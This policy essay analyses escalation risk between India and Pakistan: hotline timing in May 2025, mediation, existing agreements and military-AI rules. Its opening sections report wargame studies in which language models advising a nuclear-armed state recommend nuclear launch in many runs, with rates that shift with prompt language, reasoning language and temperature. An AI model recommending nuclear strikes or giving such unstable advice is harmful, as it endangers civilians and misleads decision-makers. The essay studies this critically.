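In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested ways to reduce escalation by language models. They repeated one of Rivera and colleagues' scenarios with a small model, Mistral 7B, and changed one thing at a time. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting for how random its answers are, roughly halved the average escalation score. Instructing the model to write private thoughts on de-escalation before acting reduced the score even more, while a 50-word summary of research on escalation had little effect.

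In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) varied the language of the question put to nine models. The models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against a rival that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory, including when the country was already winning. Some models recommended launching far less often when the question was in Japanese.

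| Study | Model | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral 7B | Lower temperature | Average escalation score 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral 7B | Instruction to consider de-escalation | Average escalation score 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Touchent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English to Japanese, sides level | Launches in 93% of runs | 17% |
| Touchent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English to Japanese, already winning | Launches in 40% of runs | 0% |
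| Touchent | Gemini Pro 3.1 | English to Japanese, already winning | Launches in 53% of runs | 13% |
| Touchent | GPT-5.2 | English to Japanese, already winning | Launches in 100% of runs | 97% |

The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. Claude Sonnet launched in 37 per cent of runs when Touchent asked the question in English but told it to reason in Japanese, and in 93 per cent when he told it to reason in English. Five of the nine models launched at about the same rate in every language. Touchent also tested French and Portuguese, but not Hindi or Urdu.

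Elbaum and Panter argue that their results should ease some of the alarm about language models in national security. Their remedies take little effort, and governments that use these models should try them. But they tested only one small model, with ten runs for each change, and their game measured only whether a country avoided escalation, so a country that gave up its territory without a fight would have scored well.

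The rules of a wargame may affect escalation as much as the model does. In September 2026, League and Dawson described in War on the Rocks a set of games in which AI players faced a border dispute between nuclear states and at first avoided war. Their players had no assigned goals and could write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives cause the escalation, but they ran only a few games and say they can't tell which difference mattered.

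These tests give governments good reasons to be careful with AI advisers. The Indian army has promised a military language model, and a staff officer may soon ask it how Pakistan would respond to a strike. The answer could depend on the language of the question, a model setting the officer doesn't know about, or chance. Asking several times, in several ways, would at least show how much the answers differ.

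The tests provide little evidence about faster targeting. A language model in Payne's game chooses between policies such as a limited strike and a nuclear threat, but the game does not simulate finding or losing launchers. Each turn lasts as long as the computer needs, so faster targeting software would not change any moves. These games also have no minister who could reject the model's advice.

### The missing experiment

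None of these studies compared groups of players who differed only in how much time they had. The claim that haste makes leaders escalate therefore remains untested in the kind of crisis to which people most often apply it.

A suitable game would start with a massacre by a militant group that may or may not have acted on its sponsor's orders. Teams would decide how their government should respond. A randomly chosen half would have 20 minutes for each decision, and the rest would have two hours. All would see the same intelligence, use the same hotline and face the same scripted rival. The organisers would record whether each team struck, whether its targets included dual-capable forces, and whether anyone asked who had ordered the massacre.

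The slower teams would have to get the same information as the faster ones, or the game would test the effect of information as well as time. In a real crisis, time also brings new information, such as the Resistance Front's retraction after Pahalgam. A second version of the game could give the slower teams a similar retraction to see whether they use it.

Another version could test how faster targeting affects leaders. Every team would have the same two hours, but half would be told that their forces could strike within an hour of an order, and the other half would be told that preparation would take three days. If the first group chose to strike more often, or approved strikes in advance, that would be direct evidence that a shorter targeting cycle changes political decisions.

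The obstacle is the number of players needed. Suppose that 30 per cent of unhurried teams would choose a dangerous target and that haste would raise this to 50 per cent. The organisers would need about 93 teams of four in each group, or 744 players in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. If haste raised the figure to 70 per cent, 24 teams in each group would be enough, or 192 players.

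Even 192 retired Indian and Pakistani officials would be hard to gather in one place. Researchers could run most of the games with junior officers and students, then repeat a few with people who have attended cabinet meetings during a crisis, to see whether the two groups play the same way.

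## Hotlines, mediators and the time needed to stop

On 10 May 2025, seven and three-quarter hours passed between Pakistan's first attempt to telephone India and the start of the ceasefire. If ending a fight always takes that long, faster strikes will mean more attacks before the fighting stops. But the longest part of the delay was the four hours before the Indian officer took the call.

### The line between the two generals

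The Indian and Pakistani armies have had a telephone line between their directors general of military operations (DGMOs) since 1971. In quiet times their staffs normally use it every week, mostly to deal with shooting or stray crossings at the Line of Control. A DGMO can get an order to the front quickly, but can't agree to a ceasefire until political leaders have decided on one.

BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026) finds that India and Pakistan kept using the hotline throughout the conflict. In some earlier crises they had stopped because each feared the other would use it to deceive. Mhairi McClafferty based the paper on interviews with former officials and nuclear experts from both countries.

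India says it sent a message over the hotline on 7 May, offering to stop if Pakistan did not escalate. If so, Pakistan had a clear offer on the first day, but the fighting continued until 10 May. Pakistan's leaders wanted to retaliate before stopping, and a better hotline would not have changed that.

The calls on the last day are easier to follow. The times are Indian, and most come from Clary's Stimson Center paper.

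| Time on 10 May | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 8.30 am | US Secretary of State Marco Rubio speaks to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
| 9.15 am | Pakistan's DGMO calls; his Indian counterpart, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, does not answer |
| By 11.30 am | Rubio speaks to India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, who reportedly insists that any offer come over the hotline |
| Shortly after noon | Pakistan asks again for a call, through its mission in Delhi |
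| 1.15 pm | The DGMOs speak briefly |
| 3.30 pm | They agree on a ceasefire |
| 5.00 pm | The ceasefire takes effect |
| 5.25 pm | President Trump announces it |
| About 6.00 pm | India announces it |

After the four-hour wait, the two sides took two and a quarter hours to reach an agreement and another hour and a half to put it into effect. Officially, Ghai missed the first call because he was in meetings. Clary thought it more likely that officials in Delhi were deciding what Ghai should say.

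General Chauhan, the former chief of defence staff, gave a blunter explanation in August 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026), he said India was determined to achieve its military objectives first and had planned more waves of strikes. The Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam (2026) also reports that he said India delayed its reply on purpose. Chauhan has an interest in making India look in control, but his version fits the second wave of Indian strikes at about 10 am.

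So more than half of the time it took to stop was probably India's choice. Faster targeting makes such a delay more dangerous. In seven and three-quarter hours, the two sides would complete two exchanges of fire at a rate of one every three hours, but twelve at one every 36 minutes. If each exchange carried a 0.2 per cent chance of disaster, a figure invented for illustration, the total risk would rise from 0.4 to 2.4 per cent.

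Crises have also become quicker to end. In 1999 the fighting at Kargil continued for about three weeks after Pakistan's prime minister flew to Washington for help. In 2019 Pakistan returned the captured pilot two days after the air battle. In 2025 the ceasefire took effect less than 20 hours after Vice President Vance's warning to Modi. This is partly because leaders had less to undo each time. Pakistan had to withdraw soldiers from mountains in 1999 and hand over a prisoner in 2019, but in 2025 both sides only had to stop firing. If either army had seized territory, the calls of 10 May would probably not have been enough to end the fighting.

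### What the Americans did

Rubio was already calling both governments on 8 May, the day Vance described the war as none of America's business. He urged them to de-escalate and talk to each other directly. Crisis Group lists Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Iran among the others who pressed for restraint, but judges that American diplomacy had the most influence.

The Wall Street Journal, which BASIC cites, published the only account of the intelligence that alarmed Washington on 9 May. It reported that the intelligence suggested India had launched a BrahMos missile at Pakistan, and that officials feared nuclear escalation. A BrahMos launch can't be the whole explanation for the alarm, because debris found in Pakistan indicates that India had already used the missile on 7 May.

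In his call with Munir, Rubio offered American help in starting "constructive talks". Clary explains that the offer may have mattered to Pakistan because India has insisted since 1972 on settling their disputes without outsiders and has firmly resisted mediation over Kashmir. Talks with American help would therefore have been a gain for Pakistan.

Pakistan may also have used a nuclear signal to get Washington's attention. At about 8 am Indian time, Reuters reported that Prime Minister Sharif had called a meeting of the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. About three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled. Clary thinks the announcement may have prompted Rubio's call to Munir, though it is unclear which came first.

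The three governments have since disagreed about who ended the fighting. Trump announced a ceasefire after "a long night of talks mediated by the United States" and later said he had used trade as an inducement. Pakistan thanked him, but its military spokesman said that "Pakistan never requested a ceasefire" and that the offer came from India. India says that Pakistan asked for the ceasefire over the hotline and that the two armies settled it between themselves. It denies that trade played any part. It also denies agreeing to the talks that Rubio announced that day, on "a broad set of issues at a neutral site".

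India and Pakistan may each believe their own version. India had said since 7 May that it would only respond to Pakistani attacks, so Rubio could fairly have told Munir that India would stop if Pakistan did. When Pakistan's DGMO then telephoned, India could just as fairly see the call as a Pakistani request for a halt.

The State Department published its summary of Rubio's call with Munir 45 minutes before Pakistan first tried the hotline, which suggests that Rubio's role was substantial. But Chauhan now says that Pakistan sought a ceasefire because it believed its own strikes had worked. If he is right, Rubio helped arrange a halt that Pakistan already wanted.

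According to Hindustan Times' *‘It didn’t leak from us’* (2026), Chauhan has also hinted that Pakistan passed the details of the ceasefire to Washington. That might explain how Trump could announce it before India did, but not why Rubio called both sides that morning.

### Whether a mediator will be available next time

Elizabeth Threlkeld, a South Asia specialist at the Stimson Center, expects mediation to be harder in the next crisis. In *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs, she argues that Indian and Pakistani military planners have spent the past year learning how to strike "faster, farther, and in greater volume". They also seem more confident that heavy conventional fighting would not lead to nuclear war. Trump's repeated claims to have prevented a nuclear war have angered India, which could make Indian leaders less willing to accept American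 help.

Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn* (2026) reports similar concerns at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. The institute notes that American ties with Pakistan have strengthened since the conflict, and that Pakistan's mediation between the United States and Iran has added to Indian fears of an American tilt towards Pakistan. Australia's Lowy Institute also expects American mediation to be less likely.

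American mediation will probably be harder in future, but India's public denials are a poor guide to what it does in private. Modi took Vance's call and Jaishankar took Rubio's. India had also accepted American help in the crises of 1990, 1999 and 2001–02 while rejecting mediation over Kashmir. Indian ministers now expect an American president to claim the credit publicly, so they may still take the calls but wait longer before agreeing to anything.

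American officials can also be slow to turn their attention to a crisis. The Bulwark's *Can Trump Handle the India-Pakistan Crisis?* reports that in 2019 many senior officials were occupied by talks with North Korea and the Taliban, and took some time to urge restraint on India and Pakistan. In 2025 the White House took about a day to move from indifference to alarm. If exchanges came every half-hour, dozens would take place during a one-day delay.

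Threlkeld therefore wants the United States and its partners to prepare and test a "playbook" for rapid decisions. It could settle in advance who calls whom and what they can offer. This would speed up the mediator's decisions, which is easier than persuading two hostile armies to slow down.

She also recommends quiet contact between the two countries, and some has resumed. *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* (Yousaf, 2026) reports that serving officials from both countries joined unofficial talks on crisis communication in Sri Lanka in June. *What's Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor* (Singh, 2026) calls the reopening of such a channel rare. Such contact has worked before. Secret talks facilitated by the United Arab Emirates led the two armies to recommit in 2021 to a ceasefire along the Line of Control. After the 2025 fighting, the DGMOs also agreed over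 the hotline to pull back troops in phases. By September 2025, according to Crisis Group, both militaries supported a more permanent arrangement for de-escalation.

### What the existing agreements cover

India and Pakistan have several agreements meant to prevent misunderstandings. Most date from before either side had attack drones or long-range cruise missiles.

| Agreement | What it requires | What it leaves out |
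|---|---|---|
| Nuclear installations, 1988 | No attacks on reactors, enrichment plants and similar sites; an exchange of lists every 1 January | Air bases, missile units and nuclear command centres |
| Airspace, 1991 | Combat aircraft stay at least 10 km from the other side's airspace; prompt investigation of accidental violations | Missiles; it does not mention drones |
| Missile tests, 2005 | At least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | Cruise missiles, drones and any launch that is not a test |
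| Nuclear accidents, 2007 | Immediate notice of a nuclear-weapon accident that could spread fallout or risk nuclear war | Accidents with conventional weapons |

Some of McClafferty's interviewees credit the 1988 agreement with keeping nuclear sites off the target lists in May 2025. Neither side is known to have deliberately attacked such a site. But the agreement did not protect the Nur Khan air base, and India's strike there caused some of the greatest alarm of the conflict.

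None of the four agreements covered the accidental BrahMos launch of 9 March 2022. The missile was neither an aircraft nor a ballistic missile, nobody was testing it, and India classifies it as conventional. The hotline was available, but Pakistan complained that India had not warned it immediately. Pakistan's military publicly described the missile on 10 March, and India admitted the launch the next day.

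India had the equipment to tell Pakistan sooner. Its commanders must have known within minutes that nobody had ordered an attack, even if they needed much longer to find out what had gone wrong. But no agreement clearly obliged them to say so at once, and admitting the mistake was embarrassing. A call would probably not have reached Pakistan's air-defence crews before impact, but it could have reached Pakistan's leaders before they decided how to respond, which matters more for escalation.

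### Proposals to protect time for decisions

Most reform proposals would affect one part of a crisis, so it helps to group them by the period they would lengthen or protect.

| Proposal | What it would lengthen or protect |
|---|---|
| Standing communications secretariat | Leaders' ability to interpret the other side's acts |
| New hotlines | Time to negotiate between exchanges |
| Rapid clarification of accidents | The decision whether to reply |
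| Lists of sensitive targets | The choice of targets |
| Human checks on dual-capable targets | The last steps of the targeting cycle |

BASIC first proposed the secretariat in 2024. According to Wheeler and colleagues, officials and experts from both countries could use it to compare their memories of past crises and run longer simulations. Participants in the Bahrain simulations also suggested publishing a shared dictionary of terms such as "restraint" and "restoring deterrence" in Hindi, Urdu and Punjabi. This work, done between crises, might help leaders read an attack more accurately without slowing anyone down, but the secretariat's staff would need access to ministers for their advice to matter during a war.

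The same participants wanted hotlines connecting the leaders, national security advisers and heads of each armed service with their counterparts. A line between the air forces makes the most sense, because the DGMOs are army officers and the most dangerous strikes of 2025 came from the air.

The case for high-level lines is weaker. On the night of 27 February 2019, Pakistan's high commissioner in Delhi said that Imran Khan wanted to speak to Modi. According to the memoir of Ajay Bisaria, then India's envoy to Pakistan, Modi's office replied that he was unavailable. Shortly before the 2025 fighting, Pakistan made its intelligence chief national security adviser, which gave India's adviser a counterpart. Pakistan's military later said the two advisers had not spoken directly. In both cases a channel existed, but at least one government did not want to use it. BASIC's second simulation escalated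 quickly even though the two teams spoke in every round.

A duty to clarify accidents would fill the gap the BrahMos case exposed. Within perhaps half an hour of a stray missile, a lost drone or a strike on the wrong target, the responsible side would have to state what it had launched, whether it had meant to hit that place and whether more weapons were coming. It should not have to explain the cause so soon, because an army may need weeks to learn whether a targeting error came from the software, an outdated file or the officer who approved the strike.

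The other side cannot verify a hotline message saying that a strike was an accident. Suppose that a government always reports a real accident, and falsely claims one after 40 per cent of its deliberate strikes. If Pakistan initially thought an accident and an attack equally likely, India's message would raise the chance of an accident to 71 per cent. In the middle of a war, Pakistan might start with only a 5 per cent chance that a given missile was an accident, and the same message would raise it to 12 per cent. Clarification is therefore most useful in peacetime or early in a crisis. Later it would need support from an action that would put a lying government at a disadvantage, such as a pause in firing.

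Governments may also prefer denial. Pakistan denied two nights of drone attacks in May 2025, and for 15 months India gave no public explanation of the munition near the Kirana Hills. A rule that covers only accidents would at least not require either side to admit to a deliberate attack.

Lists of sensitive targets raise a harder problem of secrecy. Wheeler and colleagues recommend adding newer facilities to the 1988 lists and banning both physical attacks and cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. That could work for a few fixed headquarters whose locations are already public. But Pakistan would never give India a list of its mobile launchers, because their safety depends on India not finding them. India would also refuse to spare every air base that houses nuclear-capable aircraft, since Pakistan could then safely fly conventional fighters from those bases.

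Each country could instead keep its own list of places not to strike without a minister's approval. The countries would not have to exchange secrets, and targeting software could flag any target within a few kilometres of a listed site. The list's accuracy would depend on the country's intelligence.

Human checks work in a similar way. A second officer, with information the first did not have, would review any target that might carry or control nuclear weapons. Some targets would escape during the review. If a launcher stays in the open for 20 minutes and the check takes 15, the army has five minutes left to hit it, too few for most weapons. An army that expects conventional missiles from that launcher will resent the rule. It also could not confirm that its rival was following a similar rule. But the check would apply to only a small share of targets. India would benefit even if Pakistan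 did nothing similar, because India too would suffer if Pakistan thought its nuclear forces were under attack.

Extending the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles would be simpler. Both countries already notify each other of ballistic missile tests, and notice of a test reveals little that radar would not detect. The extension would reduce false alarms in peacetime, but it would not help in a war, when neither side announces its launches.

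Some people fear that any safeguard against escalation encourages leaders to take risks. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that unusually favourable American treatment emboldened India to bomb Balakot in 2019. Pakistan may also be tempted if, as Kapur argued, it expects a crisis to bring outside help over Kashmir. The events of 2025 partly counter this fear, because both countries escalated in the two nights after Vance suggested that the United States would stay out. The fear also applies more to mediators than to clarification or human checks, which guard against mistakes but do not protect a government from the consequences of a deliberate attack.

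### Rules for military AI

Pakistan wants binding international limits. It has called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2013, and in September 2024 it endorsed a non-binding "blueprint" for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul. Its ambassador to the UN also told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that nuclear weapons must stay under human control, according to The Express Tribune.

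India is more reluctant and did not endorse the Seoul blueprint. In 2023 it was one of the few states that voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and it abstained on another in December 2024. Its diplomats have said that a binding treaty would be premature and that discussion belongs in the existing weapons talks in Geneva.

These positions follow each side's interests. India has the larger technology industry and expects AI to add to its conventional advantage, so it would lose more from limits. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave much of the danger between the two countries in place, because it might not cover software that only recommends targets. A bilateral promise that people will decide on any nuclear launch looks more attainable, since neither government has said it wants a machine to make that decision, but such a promise would not affect how fast either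 side strikes with conventional weapons.
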